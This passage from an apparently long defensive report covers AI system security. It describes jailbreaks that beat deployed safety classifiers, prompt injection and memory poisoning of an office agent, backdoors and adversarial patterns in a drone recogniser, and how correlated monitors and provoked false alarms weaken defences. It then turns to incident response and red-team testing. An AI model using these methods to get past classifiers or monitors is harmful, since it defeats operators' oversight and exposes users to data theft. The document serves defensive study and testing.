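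An automated attack then succeeded where almost all the human attackers had failed. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes a method that got past Anthropic's constitutional classifiers for about $330 and 660,000 queries, and past the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5 for about $210 and 800,000 queries. Against Anthropic's classifiers, the attack combined with basic prompting strategies raised the average score of answers to a set of harmful biology questions from 0% to 68%. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Both companies have since developed countermeasures.

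Developers can fix a known vulnerability quickly. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to an attack Anthropic already knew about.

Attacks are harder for System B's monitor to detect than dangerous requests are for these filters. The filters screen for a few dangerous subjects that most users never mention, whereas the monitor has to recognise planted instructions to search files or send messages, which users also routinely ask System B to do. System B's operator shouldn't expect to match a refusal rate of 0.05% without missing more attacks.

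### What a beaten detector still provides

A detector that a determined attacker can beat still stops many other attackers. Nasr and colleagues concluded that detectors are "useful—but limited"; they are useful because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Most of the attacks System B receives may be of this kind. AISI spent only $330 on queries, but its attack also took months of expert work that few people who send phishing messages could have done.

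Computer Weekly reported AISI's finding that its testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak in later generations of models, up from minutes in earlier ones, although every system was still vulnerable. The delay protects a system only if someone uses it to respond, though it may also make an attacker choose an easier target.

A filter can also make a successful attack less useful, but an operator shouldn't count on this. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. A later study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), found that the strongest attack that got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers reduced the models' capability by less than 5%.

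Failed attempts can also provide evidence of an attack. AISI's 660,000 queries equal about 13 days of System B's entire traffic, and many of them set off the classifier. The researchers' accounts were exempt from bans, but AISI notes that the repeated flags would probably have gotten ordinary accounts banned. It therefore recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests, since better checks of single requests may not stop such an attack.

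Companies have begun to offer this kind of monitoring to business customers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that an Anthropic service for spotting misuse spread over many requests had entered public beta. The service is for customers who don't let Anthropic retain their conversations, and the data stay in the customer's own cloud. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

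An attacker leaves this evidence only by practising on the defended system. If System B uses a filter that anyone can download, an attacker can test messages on a private copy and send only the one that works. An attacker could likewise practise on a public vehicle detector before trying to deceive System A.

### Layers that fail together

Operators often combine detectors in the hope that each will catch what the others miss. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent. If both find the same attacks difficult, they will miss more:

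share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the shares that each detector misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. When ρ is zero, only the first term remains. When the two miss rates are equal and ρ is 1, the second detector catches nothing that the first misses.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this correlation on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a monitor should block. One monitor was a set of 174 fixed rules that searched the text of the action for dangerous patterns. The others, called judges, were language models that read the action and gave a verdict. Yang also counted an action as caught if a monitor referred it to a person.

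Two judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and both missed the same 5.2%. That is nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent, and corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43. Adding the second judge still halved the misses, but an operator who assumed independence would have expected a reduction of almost 90%. The rules alone missed 13.4% and one judge alone missed 10.5%, but the two together missed only 1.3%, about what would be expected if their misses were independent.

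The rules and the judge probably complemented each other because they work differently. Improving one layer doesn't always improve the combination. When Yang added more rules, the rule layer missed 20% fewer dangerous actions by its own earlier standard, but the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed.

Correlation also affects false alarms. Suppose System B has two monitors that each catch 90% of attacks and flag 0.1% of harmless requests. The operator can raise an alarm when either monitor flags a request, or only when both do. The table compares monitors whose errors are independent with monitors whose misses and false alarms both have a correlation of 0.43.

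| Alarm when | Correlation | Attacks caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either flags | 0 | 4.95 | 100 | 5% |
| Either flags | 0.43 | 4.76 | 78 | 6% |
| Both flag | 0 | 4.05 | 0.05 | 99% |
| Both flag | 0.43 | 4.24 | 22 | 16% |

Requiring two monitors to agree before raising an alarm would almost eliminate false alarms while still catching four attacks a day, if the monitors' errors are independent. If their errors are correlated, five out of six alarms would still be false. Before buying a second monitor to reduce the analysts' work, the operator should run both on the same traffic and count how often they make the same mistakes.

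Yang's figures come from fixed examples, without an attacker who adapts. Alotaibi and Ahmed used an adaptive attacker to test seven safeguards around a small, weakly protected language model. Without safeguards, the main attack succeeded on 74% of the harmful requests. A guard classifier alone reduced this to 3%, another safeguard reduced it only to 65%, and the other five made no clear difference. A second type of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time against the guard classifier. Seven layers therefore gave little more protection than the guard classifier alone, and how well the classifier worked depended on the attack.

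The full set of layers also wrongly refused 83% of the harmless test prompts, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed would have predicted 60% from separate measurements of each layer.

Choosing detectors that use different information helps to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made less similar errors than two separate classifiers, and that the probe and classifier worked better together than either did alone. But one probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, which distinguished ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well (AUC 0.93), blocked none of the prompts that an attacker had designed to get past it.

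## What should happen once an attack is suspected?

Staff first limit the harm, usually before anyone knows whether an attack caused the alarm. They then preserve the evidence, find the cause, repair the system, check the repair, return the system to service and tell the people who need to know. These steps can overlap. For example, some ways of limiting harm destroy evidence, so staff have to copy it first.

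A hasty response can also help the attacker. Staff may retrain the model on data the attacker supplied, restore an old version with the same weakness, or switch the system off because of alarms the attacker triggered.

### Who decides

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes a sample division of roles, which organisations are meant to adapt.

| Task | Answers for it | Does the work | Gives advice |
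|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Incident commander | AI engineers | – |
| Investigate | AI engineers | AI engineers | Incident commander |
| Take the model offline | Incident commander | AI engineers | Lawyers |
| Communicate with outsiders | Lawyers | Communications staff | Incident commander |
| Write the final review | Incident commander | AI engineers | Lawyers and communications staff |

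Taking a model offline could require consulting a lawyer in the middle of the night, so the coalition advises organisations to decide beforehand who has the authority to act and what thresholds should trigger a decision. The operator of System B, the office assistant, might let the engineer on duty withdraw the assistant's permission to send messages but allow only the incident commander to shut it down completely.

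The framework covers language models and agents, so the table needs some changes for System A, the drone's vehicle recogniser. The officer whose mission depends on the drone should have a say in whether to switch off the recogniser, since troops may be relying on it.

If an outside supplier runs the model, System B's operator can withdraw the assistant's tools, but only the supplier can repair the model. The Coalition for Secure AI makes suppliers responsible for the model's basic robustness, and customers for filtering in their own applications and for detecting incidents. It published separate guidance on shared responsibility in May 2026, according to *CoSAI Year 2*.

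### Limiting harm and keeping the evidence

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment, including copies of the model's parameters and the database from which an assistant retrieves documents. However, the attack may continue while staff make the copies. One solution is to start with a measure that changes no data, such as withdrawing System B's permission to send messages. This stops it from e-mailing files to an attacker but leaves its logs and stored documents intact. Staff can then copy everything before they delete the malicious e-mail or clear the assistant's memory.

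The best measure depends on how the attack got in. In the coalition's sample playbook for prompt injection, staff suspend the session if the injected instructions came from the user, filter the document or remove the offending content if they came from a retrieved document, and take the agent offline if they were in its configuration.

| Measure | Cost to the mission |
|---|---|
| Isolate one message, session or data source | Little, but the attack may continue by another route |
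| Withdraw a permission | Employees do that part of the work themselves |
| Switch to a simpler model | Worse results on ordinary inputs |
| Return to an earlier version | Loss of recent improvements |
| Bring in a reserve model | Building and maintaining a second model; the opponent can start studying it |
| Hand over to a person | Slower work, and mistakes from fatigue or inattention |
| Switch the system off | Loss of everything it does |

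Handing all of System B's work to people would be impractical. At two minutes each, the 50,000 daily requests would take about 1,670 hours. If 2,000 of them involved sending something outside the organisation, and a person needed one minute to approve each, approvals would take about 33 hours a day, or the working day of about four people. The assistant could continue to do everything else.

### Switching to a simpler model

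Some systems can switch to a fallback automatically. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes runtime assurance, in which a high-performing but unreliable model runs alongside a less capable but more dependable one. A decision module chooses in real time which output to use. The module may check whether the system is in a state that was rare in training, whether the input or output is outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change to the input would change the output.

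The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes runtime assurance as a wrapper that can steer a system into a safe condition. This works best where engineers can define safe behaviour. For example, a drone's flight controller can take over when the AI commands too low an altitude. The National Academies committee describes a similar watchdog that takes control when a system's output leaves preset limits. But such limits wouldn't protect System A's recogniser, because "no vehicle here" is a normal output. Its decision module would have to find something suspicious in the image or compare the result with another sensor's data.

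The fallback also has to be good enough to justify the switch. In the earlier example, the opponent had treated one vehicle in a hundred, and the recogniser found 95% of the ordinary vehicles but only 5% of the treated ones. Suppose a simpler model, which the pattern doesn't affect, finds 80% of both. The table gives the results for 1,000 vehicles.

| Vehicles found | Normal model | Simpler model |
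|---|---|---|
| Of 990 ordinary vehicles | 940.5 | 792 |
| Of 10 treated vehicles | 0.5 | 8 |

Switching finds 7.5 more treated vehicles but loses 148.5 ordinary ones. It is worthwhile only if a treated vehicle is about 20 times as valuable to find as an ordinary one, which may be true if the opponent is hiding missile launchers. Switching only for suspicious images, or only along one road, would lose far fewer ordinary vehicles.

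Runtime assurance has drawbacks even when no one is attacking. The two guidebooks mention extra computing, more complicated verification and the difficulty of defining a safe boundary. The switch to a fallback can also fail, for instance by happening too late to keep control of a moving vehicle. If the fallback is a human operator, designers have to allow for fatigue, bias and slow reactions.

### Older versions and reserve models

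Returning to an earlier version is quick if the developers have kept it, but they need to know when the weakness began. Suppose System A's June model detects one type of truck in only 2 of 40 reference photographs, instead of the usual 38. The developers run the same photographs through the archived versions to see when the drop began.

| Version | Trucks found, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| February | 38 |
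| March | 38 |
| April | 31 |
| May | 14 |
| June | 2 |

Returning to the May version would restore most of the fault. The March version looks like the last good one, although the photographs can't rule out a backdoor with an unknown trigger. The developers also have to keep the suspect images out of the next retraining, or the fault will come back.

A rollback is less useful against evasion, because a pattern that fools one model often fools a related one. Before restoring an old version, the developers should test it on images of the treated vehicles. An old filter for System B needs a similar check, because it will lack any protections added since.

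The National Academies committee suggested that the Air Force consider "battle reserve" models, but didn't explain how they would work. The advantage of holding a model back is that an opponent can't test attacks on it until it enters service. But if it resembles the model already in service, the same attack may work on both, and if both learned from the same monthly images, both may have been poisoned. The developers would therefore need to give the reserve model a different design, train it on separately checked data, and keep it current with new terrain and vehicles.

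### Alarms that the attacker provokes

The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) classifies organisations by how well they can observe an AI system and how well they can control it. An organisation that can control a system but cannot see what is causing a problem tends to overreact, for example by suspending the whole system.

An attacker could exploit this tendency. If every alarm suspended System B for 30 minutes, 48 well-timed e-mails a day would keep it off continuously. The e-mails would only have to set off the monitor, not fool the assistant. An opponent could also spread odd-looking but harmless patterns across a valley so that System A switched to its weaker model there.

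Waiting for proof would give an attacker more time. A reasonable compromise is to let the monitor take small, reversible steps automatically, such as isolating one e-mail, but require a person's decision or independent evidence before a wider shutdown. The operator should also count the automatic steps, since a sudden increase may mean someone is triggering them on purpose.

### Finding the source

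A language model may give a different answer to the same input, so investigators can't rely on reproducing an incident. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends keeping the standing instructions, the user's prompt, the settings, the model's exact response and a record of every outside tool it used. If investigators use an AI program to analyse this material, they should isolate the program, because malicious text in the logs could compromise it too.

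Richard and colleagues describe three ways to find out why an agent's behaviour changed. In tracing, investigators follow the logs to see which memories, tools and messages the agent used. This narrows the search but doesn't establish which caused the change. In replay, they run the task again with recorded responses in place of live tools, and can change one item at a time. In state fuzzing, they vary the agent's memory while keeping everything else fixed, and compare the results with those of an agent that has no memory.

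Suppose System B, which keeps notes between sessions, sends a copy of an invoice to an unknown address. The trace shows that the system used the employee's request, the invoice and a stored note about where to send invoices. Investigators replay the task 20 times under each of three conditions.

| Replay | Copies sent to the unknown address |
|---|---|
| Everything as recorded | 18 of 20 |
| A harmless invoice in place of the original | 17 of 20 |
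| The stored note removed | 0 of 20 |

The note is almost certainly the cause. If the assistant recorded the note's origin when saving it, the investigators can trace it to an e-mail that arrived on Monday. However, Richard and colleagues report that agents seldom record where their memories came from. Replay may also miss a cause that was never logged.

Operators can also keep a frozen copy of the agent, with the model, settings and starting memory that testers approved, and give it a sample of the same live inputs. If only the deployed agent misbehaves, its accumulated memory is a likely cause. If both misbehave, clearing the memory won't be enough.

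### Correcting an agent's memory

The first steps in the Coalition for Secure AI's playbook for a poisoned memory are to isolate the agent's session and block access to the affected part. Analysts receive a snapshot of the memory and the logs, and compare the suspicious entries with earlier harmless ones. They then delete or relabel the bad entries. If the attack has affected the agent's planning, they also reset or retrain the agent.

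Deleting the original note may not be enough. By Thursday, System B may have included Monday's false note in a weekly summary and passed it to a second agent that handles payments. If staff delete only the original, the payments agent still has the false address, and System B may read the summary and save the note again.

Richard and colleagues say that a system correcting such an error first has to determine which version of a fact is valid, since old and corrected entries can exist side by side. It then has to correct every summary, shared copy and planned action that depends on the false entry. One proposed method records a link whenever an agent derives one item from another, so that a program can follow the links and repair everything derived from the false entry. The links have to be recorded before the attack, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them all afterwards.

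Restoring Sunday's snapshot of the whole memory would be simpler, but it would discard four days of legitimate notes. It also wouldn't correct copies held by other agents or recall an e-mail already sent.

Corrections also take time to spread. If the payments agent updates its memory once an hour, it could keep using the false address for almost an hour after staff delete the note. Richard and colleagues consider this delay a major limitation in military command, where agents may act on false information before every copy is corrected. The safest course is to suspend actions that depend on the false entry until every agent confirms the correction.

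### Choosing a repair

The quickest repair is to block a pattern, such as a phrase in an e-mail. This takes little effort and is easy to reverse, but an attacker may be able to get around it by rewording the message. Updating a filter from examples takes longer but can stop more variants.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) compared five quick repairs, including pattern-blocking and further training of a filter. They attacked three language models with six jailbreaking strategies. For each strategy, another model imitated the observed examples to produce 1,000 new attempts that could be used to adapt the defences.

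After one real example of each strategy, the retrained filter cut the success rate more than 240-fold for attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold for unseen variants. An attack that had succeeded 60% of the time would then succeed less than 0.25% of the time, and its variants less than 4%, if they had started at the same rate. Patterns also cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on variants than the filter did. All five repairs increased refusals of harmless requests, though the retrained filter added only a few.

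The variants came from a fixed list, so the experiment didn't test an attacker who kept adapting to the repaired filter. It also assumed that someone could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, but a theft that nobody notices provides no example to learn from.

Without updates, a filter stays weak against unfamiliar attacks. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter that blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful requests blocked only 12% to 50% when researchers disguised the requests in three new ways.

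Companies have since begun to automate the updates. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the security company Sangfor has used since April 2026. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. AI agents then write about 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain the filter. An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

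About half of the new training examples are harmless, and some closely resemble the attack. For a new category of harm, such as help with illegal gambling, every harmless example is also about gambling. Otherwise the filter might learn to block the subject instead of the harmful requests. System B's filter would need a similar mix, because training it only on malicious invoices could teach it to block all invoices.

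Even at this speed, System B would handle 33,000 to 50,000 requests before the new filter was ready, so its operator should keep the relevant permission withdrawn until then. Ming and colleagues studied jailbreaks and harmful subjects, so their results don't show how well the method would stop planted instructions that ask for ordinary office tasks.

For System A, the developers can retrain the recogniser itself on correctly labelled images of treated vehicles. This is slower and may reduce performance on ordinary vehicles. The National Academies committee warned that too much training on attack examples could also let an opponent with limited access work out which attacks the developers had prepared for.

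The training images must not come straight from the attacked area, because images of treated trucks that the recogniser missed may be labelled "no vehicle", and training on them would strengthen the attack. The developers can photograph their own treated vehicles and hold back images from the affected area until another sensor or a person on the ground has confirmed what was there. System B's operator needs to know which users' messages have entered any training data. Staff should also check who sent the examples before updating a filter, because an attacker might have sent messages imitating a legitimate supplier so that the update would block the supplier's mail.

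Redesign is usually the slowest repair, but it can work against attacks that no filter recognises. System B could require an employee's approval before it sends anything to an address that appeared only in an outside e-mail. Rewording the e-mail would not remove the need for approval, though a careless employee might still grant it. Engineers could add a thermal camera to System A. Both changes add expense or inconvenience, so they make most sense where one successful attack would do serious damage. A quick filter update can reduce the risk while engineers work on the redesign.

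### Checking the repair and returning to service

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends trying to reproduce the original attack after a repair, along with penetration tests and red-team exercises. A few failed attempts to reproduce the attack are weak evidence that the repair worked. If the attack on System B's memory succeeds in none of 20 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is still about 14%. With no successes in 300 trials, the limit is about 1%.

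Test results for a repaired system apply only to the attack that the testers tried. Testers should also try variants that nobody used in making the repair, repeat older attacks, and measure how much harmless work the system now refuses. An organisation should rehearse the whole response before an incident, partly to check that someone can restore the old model.

The coalition advises a gradual return to service, with closer monitoring and approval from senior staff at important stages. System B might first read and summarise e-mail for one department, then regain access to its calendar, and later send messages. System A could fly over an area where observers on the ground can check its results. In both cases, the fallback should stay ready until the repaired system has handled enough real work to show it is stable.

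### Telling others

Some people need to know about the suspected attack before the repair is complete. Users may have to stop relying on earlier results, and a customer whose file has leaked may need to change a password or warn others. If the flaw is in a supplier's model, the supplier needs the evidence to fix it for everyone. Other units that fly System A need to know which vehicles it may have missed. Laws and contracts may set deadlines for reporting.

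The Coalition for Secure AI recommends sharing technical signs of the attack with other defenders and submitting cases to MITRE ATLAS, after removing personal data. Organisations should withhold details that would help someone repeat the attack while other systems remain vulnerable. The coalition suggests reviewing the incident internally within one to two weeks of resolving it, without blaming individuals, and then listing the changes to make, each with a named person and a deadline.

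## How are the monitor and the response themselves tested?

Testers attack the system and record what the monitor and the staff do. The National Academies committee proposed this kind of test for backdoors. Since nobody can try every possible trigger, testers should make the model fail "through a simulated backdoor attack" and check that the monitor detects the failure. The same method works for other attacks and for the whole response, from the first alarm to the return to normal service.

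### Making the model fail on purpose

Testers don't need to know a real attacker's trigger, because the monitor checks for worse results, not for the trigger. For System A, the drone's vehicle recogniser, they could train a copy of the model to misname any vehicle that carries a mark they choose. It would take less work to leave the model unchanged and use a small program to change the names on some of its detections before the analysts see them. But altering the output can't test a monitor that examines the model's internal activity, because that activity stays normal.

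The strength of the simulated attack matters as much as its type. Suppose System A uses the cumulative-sum monitor described earlier, with a normal correction rate of 2.0%, an allowance of 0.5 points and an alarm threshold of 3. Apart from chance variation, it would respond as follows.

| Correction rate during the simulated attack | Added to the sum each day | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 2.5 | Day 2 |
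| 3.5% | 1.0 | Day 4 |
| 3.0% | 0.5 | Day 7 |
| 2.4% | Nothing | Never |

Testing the monitor at several attack strengths shows how weak an attack has to be to go undetected, whereas a test at 5.0% alone would make the monitor look excellent.

This monitor counts only the analysts' corrections, so it may not raise an alarm, however strong the attack is, if the testers make the copy miss marked vehicles rather than mislabel them.

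### Running the test

*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, by Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) at Sandia National Laboratories, sets out a red-team procedure for systems that contain a learned model. The team should be independent of the people who built the system and of those who use it, so that its members can report bad results without harming their careers. It agrees on rules of engagement, attacks the system, and records the effects on the model and on everything further along. A test of the monitor and the response can follow a similar sequence:

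1. The testers choose the types and strengths of attack. For each one, they write down what the monitor and the staff ought to do.
2. They prepare a copy of the system or a protected part of live traffic. For System B, the office assistant, they might create a fictitious employee with a real mailbox, files full of false secrets, and outgoing mail that can reach only the testers.
3. A small control group keeps the list of planned attacks and has the power to stop the test. The analysts on duty don't know when the attacks will come.
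4. The testers inject the attacks at irregular times among ordinary inputs.
5. They record each alarm, what people did about it and when, and any effect on other systems.
6. They restore the system and repeat its baseline tests to check that it behaves as before.

After a test, the testers have to restore the system by deleting the planted e-mails, removing anything the assistant saved to its memory, and keeping their images out of System A's next retraining. Otherwise the test could poison the model.

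### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what an operator needs to know.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Share of attacks detected | Injected attacks that caused an alarm, divided by all injected attacks |
| False alarms per day | Alarms on harmless inputs, counted over ordinary days |
| Time to detect | From the start of the attack to the alarm |
| Time to contain | From the start of the attack until it can do no further harm |
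| Mission performance under attack | Share of the normal work that the system and its staff still do correctly, from the start of the attack until full service resumes |

Suppose the testers send System B a malicious e-mail at 10:00. The monitor raises an alarm at 10:12, an analyst opens it at 10:27, and at 10:35 the analyst withdraws the assistant's permission to send messages. Staff restore the permission at 12:35. The time to detect is 12 minutes and the time to contain is 35 minutes. The alarm went unread for 15 of those 35 minutes, so speeding up the analyst's response would help more than speeding up the monitor.

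The response also disrupts some of System B's work. System B receives about 4,200 requests during the two hours when it has no permission to send. If 4% of them involve sending something outside the organisation, about 170 requests have to wait or go to a person, while the rest continue normally. An organisation that measured only detection would miss this disruption.

Even fast detection may come too late, since an assistant can send a file in seconds. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* scores each session after it has finished, so its detection rate measures how many hijacked sessions were found afterwards, not how many harmful actions were prevented. Operators should also report the share of attacks they stopped before they caused harm.

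Average detection time can mislead because it leaves out the worst failures, the attacks the monitor missed. Suppose the monitor detects eight of ten attacks, after 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 40 minutes, and misses the other two. The average for the eight is 10 minutes. If the monitor had also missed the attack that took 40 minutes, the average would have improved to less than 6 minutes. It is safer to report that the monitor detected six of the ten attacks within 10 minutes.

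The operator must also fix the alarm threshold before the test. Testers who adjust it after seeing which attacks got through can make almost any monitor look good on those attacks. The study of hijacked agents sets thresholds on training data and never adjusts them on test data, even when the tools are unfamiliar or the attacks come from a different collection.

### How many attacks to inject

A common goal is to show, with 95% confidence, that the monitor detects at least 90% of attacks. Suppose its true detection rate is exactly 90%. The chance that it catches two attacks in a row is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance that it catches n in a row is 0.9ⁿ. The testers need enough attacks to bring this chance below 5%:

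0.9²⁸ = 0.052

0.9²⁹ = 0.047

A monitor with a detection rate of 90% or less has less than a 5% chance of catching all of 29 injected attacks. If the monitor catches all 29, that is evidence that its detection rate is above 90%.

Allowing one miss requires more attacks. The chance of at most one miss is the chance of none plus the chance of exactly one:

0.9ⁿ + n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

This is 0.052 for 45 attacks and 0.048 for 46, so the testers need 46. The extra attacks make the test fairer to a good monitor, which is more likely to pass.

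| Attacks injected | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 90% | If it is 95% | If it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 98% |

A monitor that detects 95% of attacks exceeds the 90% requirement, but it would fail the 29-attack test about three times out of four. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the monitor detects less than 90% of attacks. If attacks are easy to inject, as they are on a copy, it makes sense to use many more than the minimum.

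The testers have to choose the size of the test in advance. If they plan 29 attacks, see one miss and then extend the test to 46, they give a monitor that actually catches 90% of attacks two chances to pass. Its overall chance of passing rises from 4.7% to 7.2%.

The calculation treats every injected attack as an independent, random draw from one collection, so the result applies only to that collection. Suppose the 29 attacks on System B consist of 20 e-mails, 6 poisoned documents and 3 calendar invitations, and the monitor catches them all. For invitations alone, three detections show only that the detection rate is above about 37%, because 0.37³ is about 5%. To show 90% for each of the three types, the testers would need 29 of each, or 87 in total. Those tests would still not cover attacks through a stolen employee account.

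Copies don't count as separate attacks either. If the testers send the same message 29 times with different names in it, the monitor will probably catch all 29 or none. An adaptive attacker also looks for attacks outside the collection. The 90% figure is useful for checking that the monitor works as intended and for comparing it with last year's, but finding new ways past the monitor requires a separate, open-ended search.

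### Whether people notice and act

An alarm is useful only if someone sees it, believes it and acts in time. Suppose System B's monitor detects 90% of attacks. Analysts open 80% of those alarms promptly, believe 70% of the ones they open, and act quickly enough on 80% of the ones they believe. The monitor and analysts would then stop 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 40%, of attacks. Detecting every attack would raise this only to 45%, while getting analysts to believe 90% of the genuine alarms they open would raise it to 52%.

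Nobody has reliable general figures for these human steps. In Finding 5-3, the National Academies committee wrote that the effect of attacks on people and AI working together "has not been well understood". It recommended that the Air Force fund research into keeping fielded systems working under attack, including by direct human intervention.

More recent work suggests that the gap remains. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) observes that testing has concentrated on the technical product and neglected how it works together with its operators. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against human-AI decision-making, calls the human side "significantly underexplored". It criticises studies that test separately whether an altered input fools the AI and whether it fools a person. In practice, people's decisions depend partly on how well the AI has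 performed for them before, so an analyst who has seen System A make a thousand correct detections may not look closely at the next one.

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) studied people making decisions with the help of an AI that responded instantly but was less accurate than a slower alternative. Individual accuracy averaged 87.1% when the fast AI gave truthful guidance and 50.2% when it gave false cues. Simulated teams of eight were 99.0% accurate with truthful guidance but only about 74% accurate with false cues. Adding colleagues helped much less than one might hope, probably because the same false cue had misled many of them.

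Experts can also have trouble recognising false inputs. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, radiologists identified only 45.0% of AI-generated X-rays as synthetic, and mistook 7.6% of real ones for synthetic. Relying on analysts to notice manipulated images is therefore risky, even if they interpret genuine ones well.

Neither experiment shows how people respond to an alarm. One used fake X-rays, not images altered to deceive a diagnostic model. In the other, the AI itself gave the false cues, and there was no monitor to warn anyone. An operator has to measure the response with its own staff, so some of them should not know when the test attacks are coming.

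In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, an AI agent that used websites for them. Some of the sites had manipulative designs, but the researchers didn't tell participants that this was the subject of the study, so that they would behave naturally. System A's testers could similarly have the same analysts check images with and without the recogniser's labels, after making some of the labels false. Comparing the results would show whether the AI helped the analysts or misled them.

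Complete surprise is hard to arrange in a formal test. The US Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR) has its red team visit operators about 30 days before a test to explain what to expect, according to its *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025). Operators who know an attack is coming will probably watch more closely than usual. An office could reduce this effect by telling staff that tests will happen during the year without saying when. It should also promise not to punish individuals for what the tests reveal. Otherwise, staff may start reporting every odd e-mail to protect themselves.

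Injecting too many attacks can also change how people behave. With the sensitive setting described earlier, System B's monitor produces 4.5 real alarms and 50 false ones a day, so about 8% are real. If the testers injected 29 attacks in one day and the monitor caught 26, the share of alarms caused by real or injected attacks would rise to about 38%. Analysts would soon notice that alarms were more often worth reading. At one injected attack a day, the share would be about 10%, close to normal, but the test would take a month.

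Repeated results from the same person are also less informative than results from different people. Suppose six analysts each face five attacks, and the correlation between two results from the same analyst is 0.3. A standard correction divides the 30 results by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, so they are about as informative as 14 independent results. An operator with only a few analysts should examine each delay and its cause instead of relying on a percentage.

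### Live, simulated and replayed tests

A replay can test the monitor with few resources, but only a live or realistic exercise can show how people respond.

| Setting | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded inputs with attacks added | Testing many attacks and repeating them exactly | Leaves out the staff; if an agent acts differently, the rest of the recording no longer fits |
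| Simulation with staff at the controls | Rehearsing dangerous attacks | People may behave differently because nothing is at stake |
| Live system | Testing the whole response | Cost, disruption and possible harm |

OPTEVFOR, whose handbook covers cyberattacks in general, strongly prefers tests in the real operating environment, with the system's own operators and technicians. It allows laboratory tests when, for example, a field test would endanger life or permanently damage equipment, or when a ship or aircraft is unavailable. It warns that a laboratory can produce flaws that don't exist in the field and hide ones that do, and that authentic human responses are very difficult to get in an artificial setting. A laboratory test may therefore not show whether operators can keep a mission going and recover from an attack.

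When testers use a laboratory, OPTEVFOR requires a table of how the laboratory's hardware, software and connections differ from those of the fielded system. The test plan must also list using the laboratory as a limitation. The limitation may be minor if the two are nearly identical and a field test will follow, but it is at least major if the differences are large and no field test is scheduled.

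The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends starting with mostly simulated components and adding real ones as the system matures. Tests of a fielded system can also mix simulated and real components. Whenever System B's filter changes, its operator could replay 1,000 recorded attacks on a copy, then inject 29 attacks into the live system over the following month. If the filter catches 97% of the replayed attacks but only 22 of the 29 live ones, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The live mail server may be reformatting messages before they reach the filter.

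Software has become fairly easy to copy. Smith and colleagues suggest using containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, so that testers can change the code without damaging the working system. A container reproduces System B better than it does System A, whose results also depend on the camera, the weather and the height of the drone.

An organisation can also rehearse its response in a tabletop exercise. The *DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026), from the US Department of War (the Department of Defense's other name since 2025), describes an exercise like a wargame in which participants explore how cyberattacks would affect a mission. This is an inexpensive way to find problems such as a night shift on which nobody has the authority to switch off the assistant. But it can't measure how long a real alarm would go unread, and OPTEVFOR says that such exercises must not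 replace actual testing.

### Keeping a live test safe

A live test can interrupt the work it is meant to protect. OPTEVFOR limits this risk with two lists. Until the test ends, testers may not scan, touch or alter anything on the off-limits list. They may not target systems on the no-strike list, but may pass through those systems to reach something else. In a test of System B, the payment system might be on the off-limits list and the mail server on the no-strike list.

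Every off-limits item leaves a gap in the results, so OPTEVFOR requires a written reason for each one, such as possible injury, permanent damage or interruption of real operations. A lack of spare parts is not enough by itself. The programme must also find another way to evaluate the item. System B's testers, for example, could attack a copy of the payment system that holds no money.

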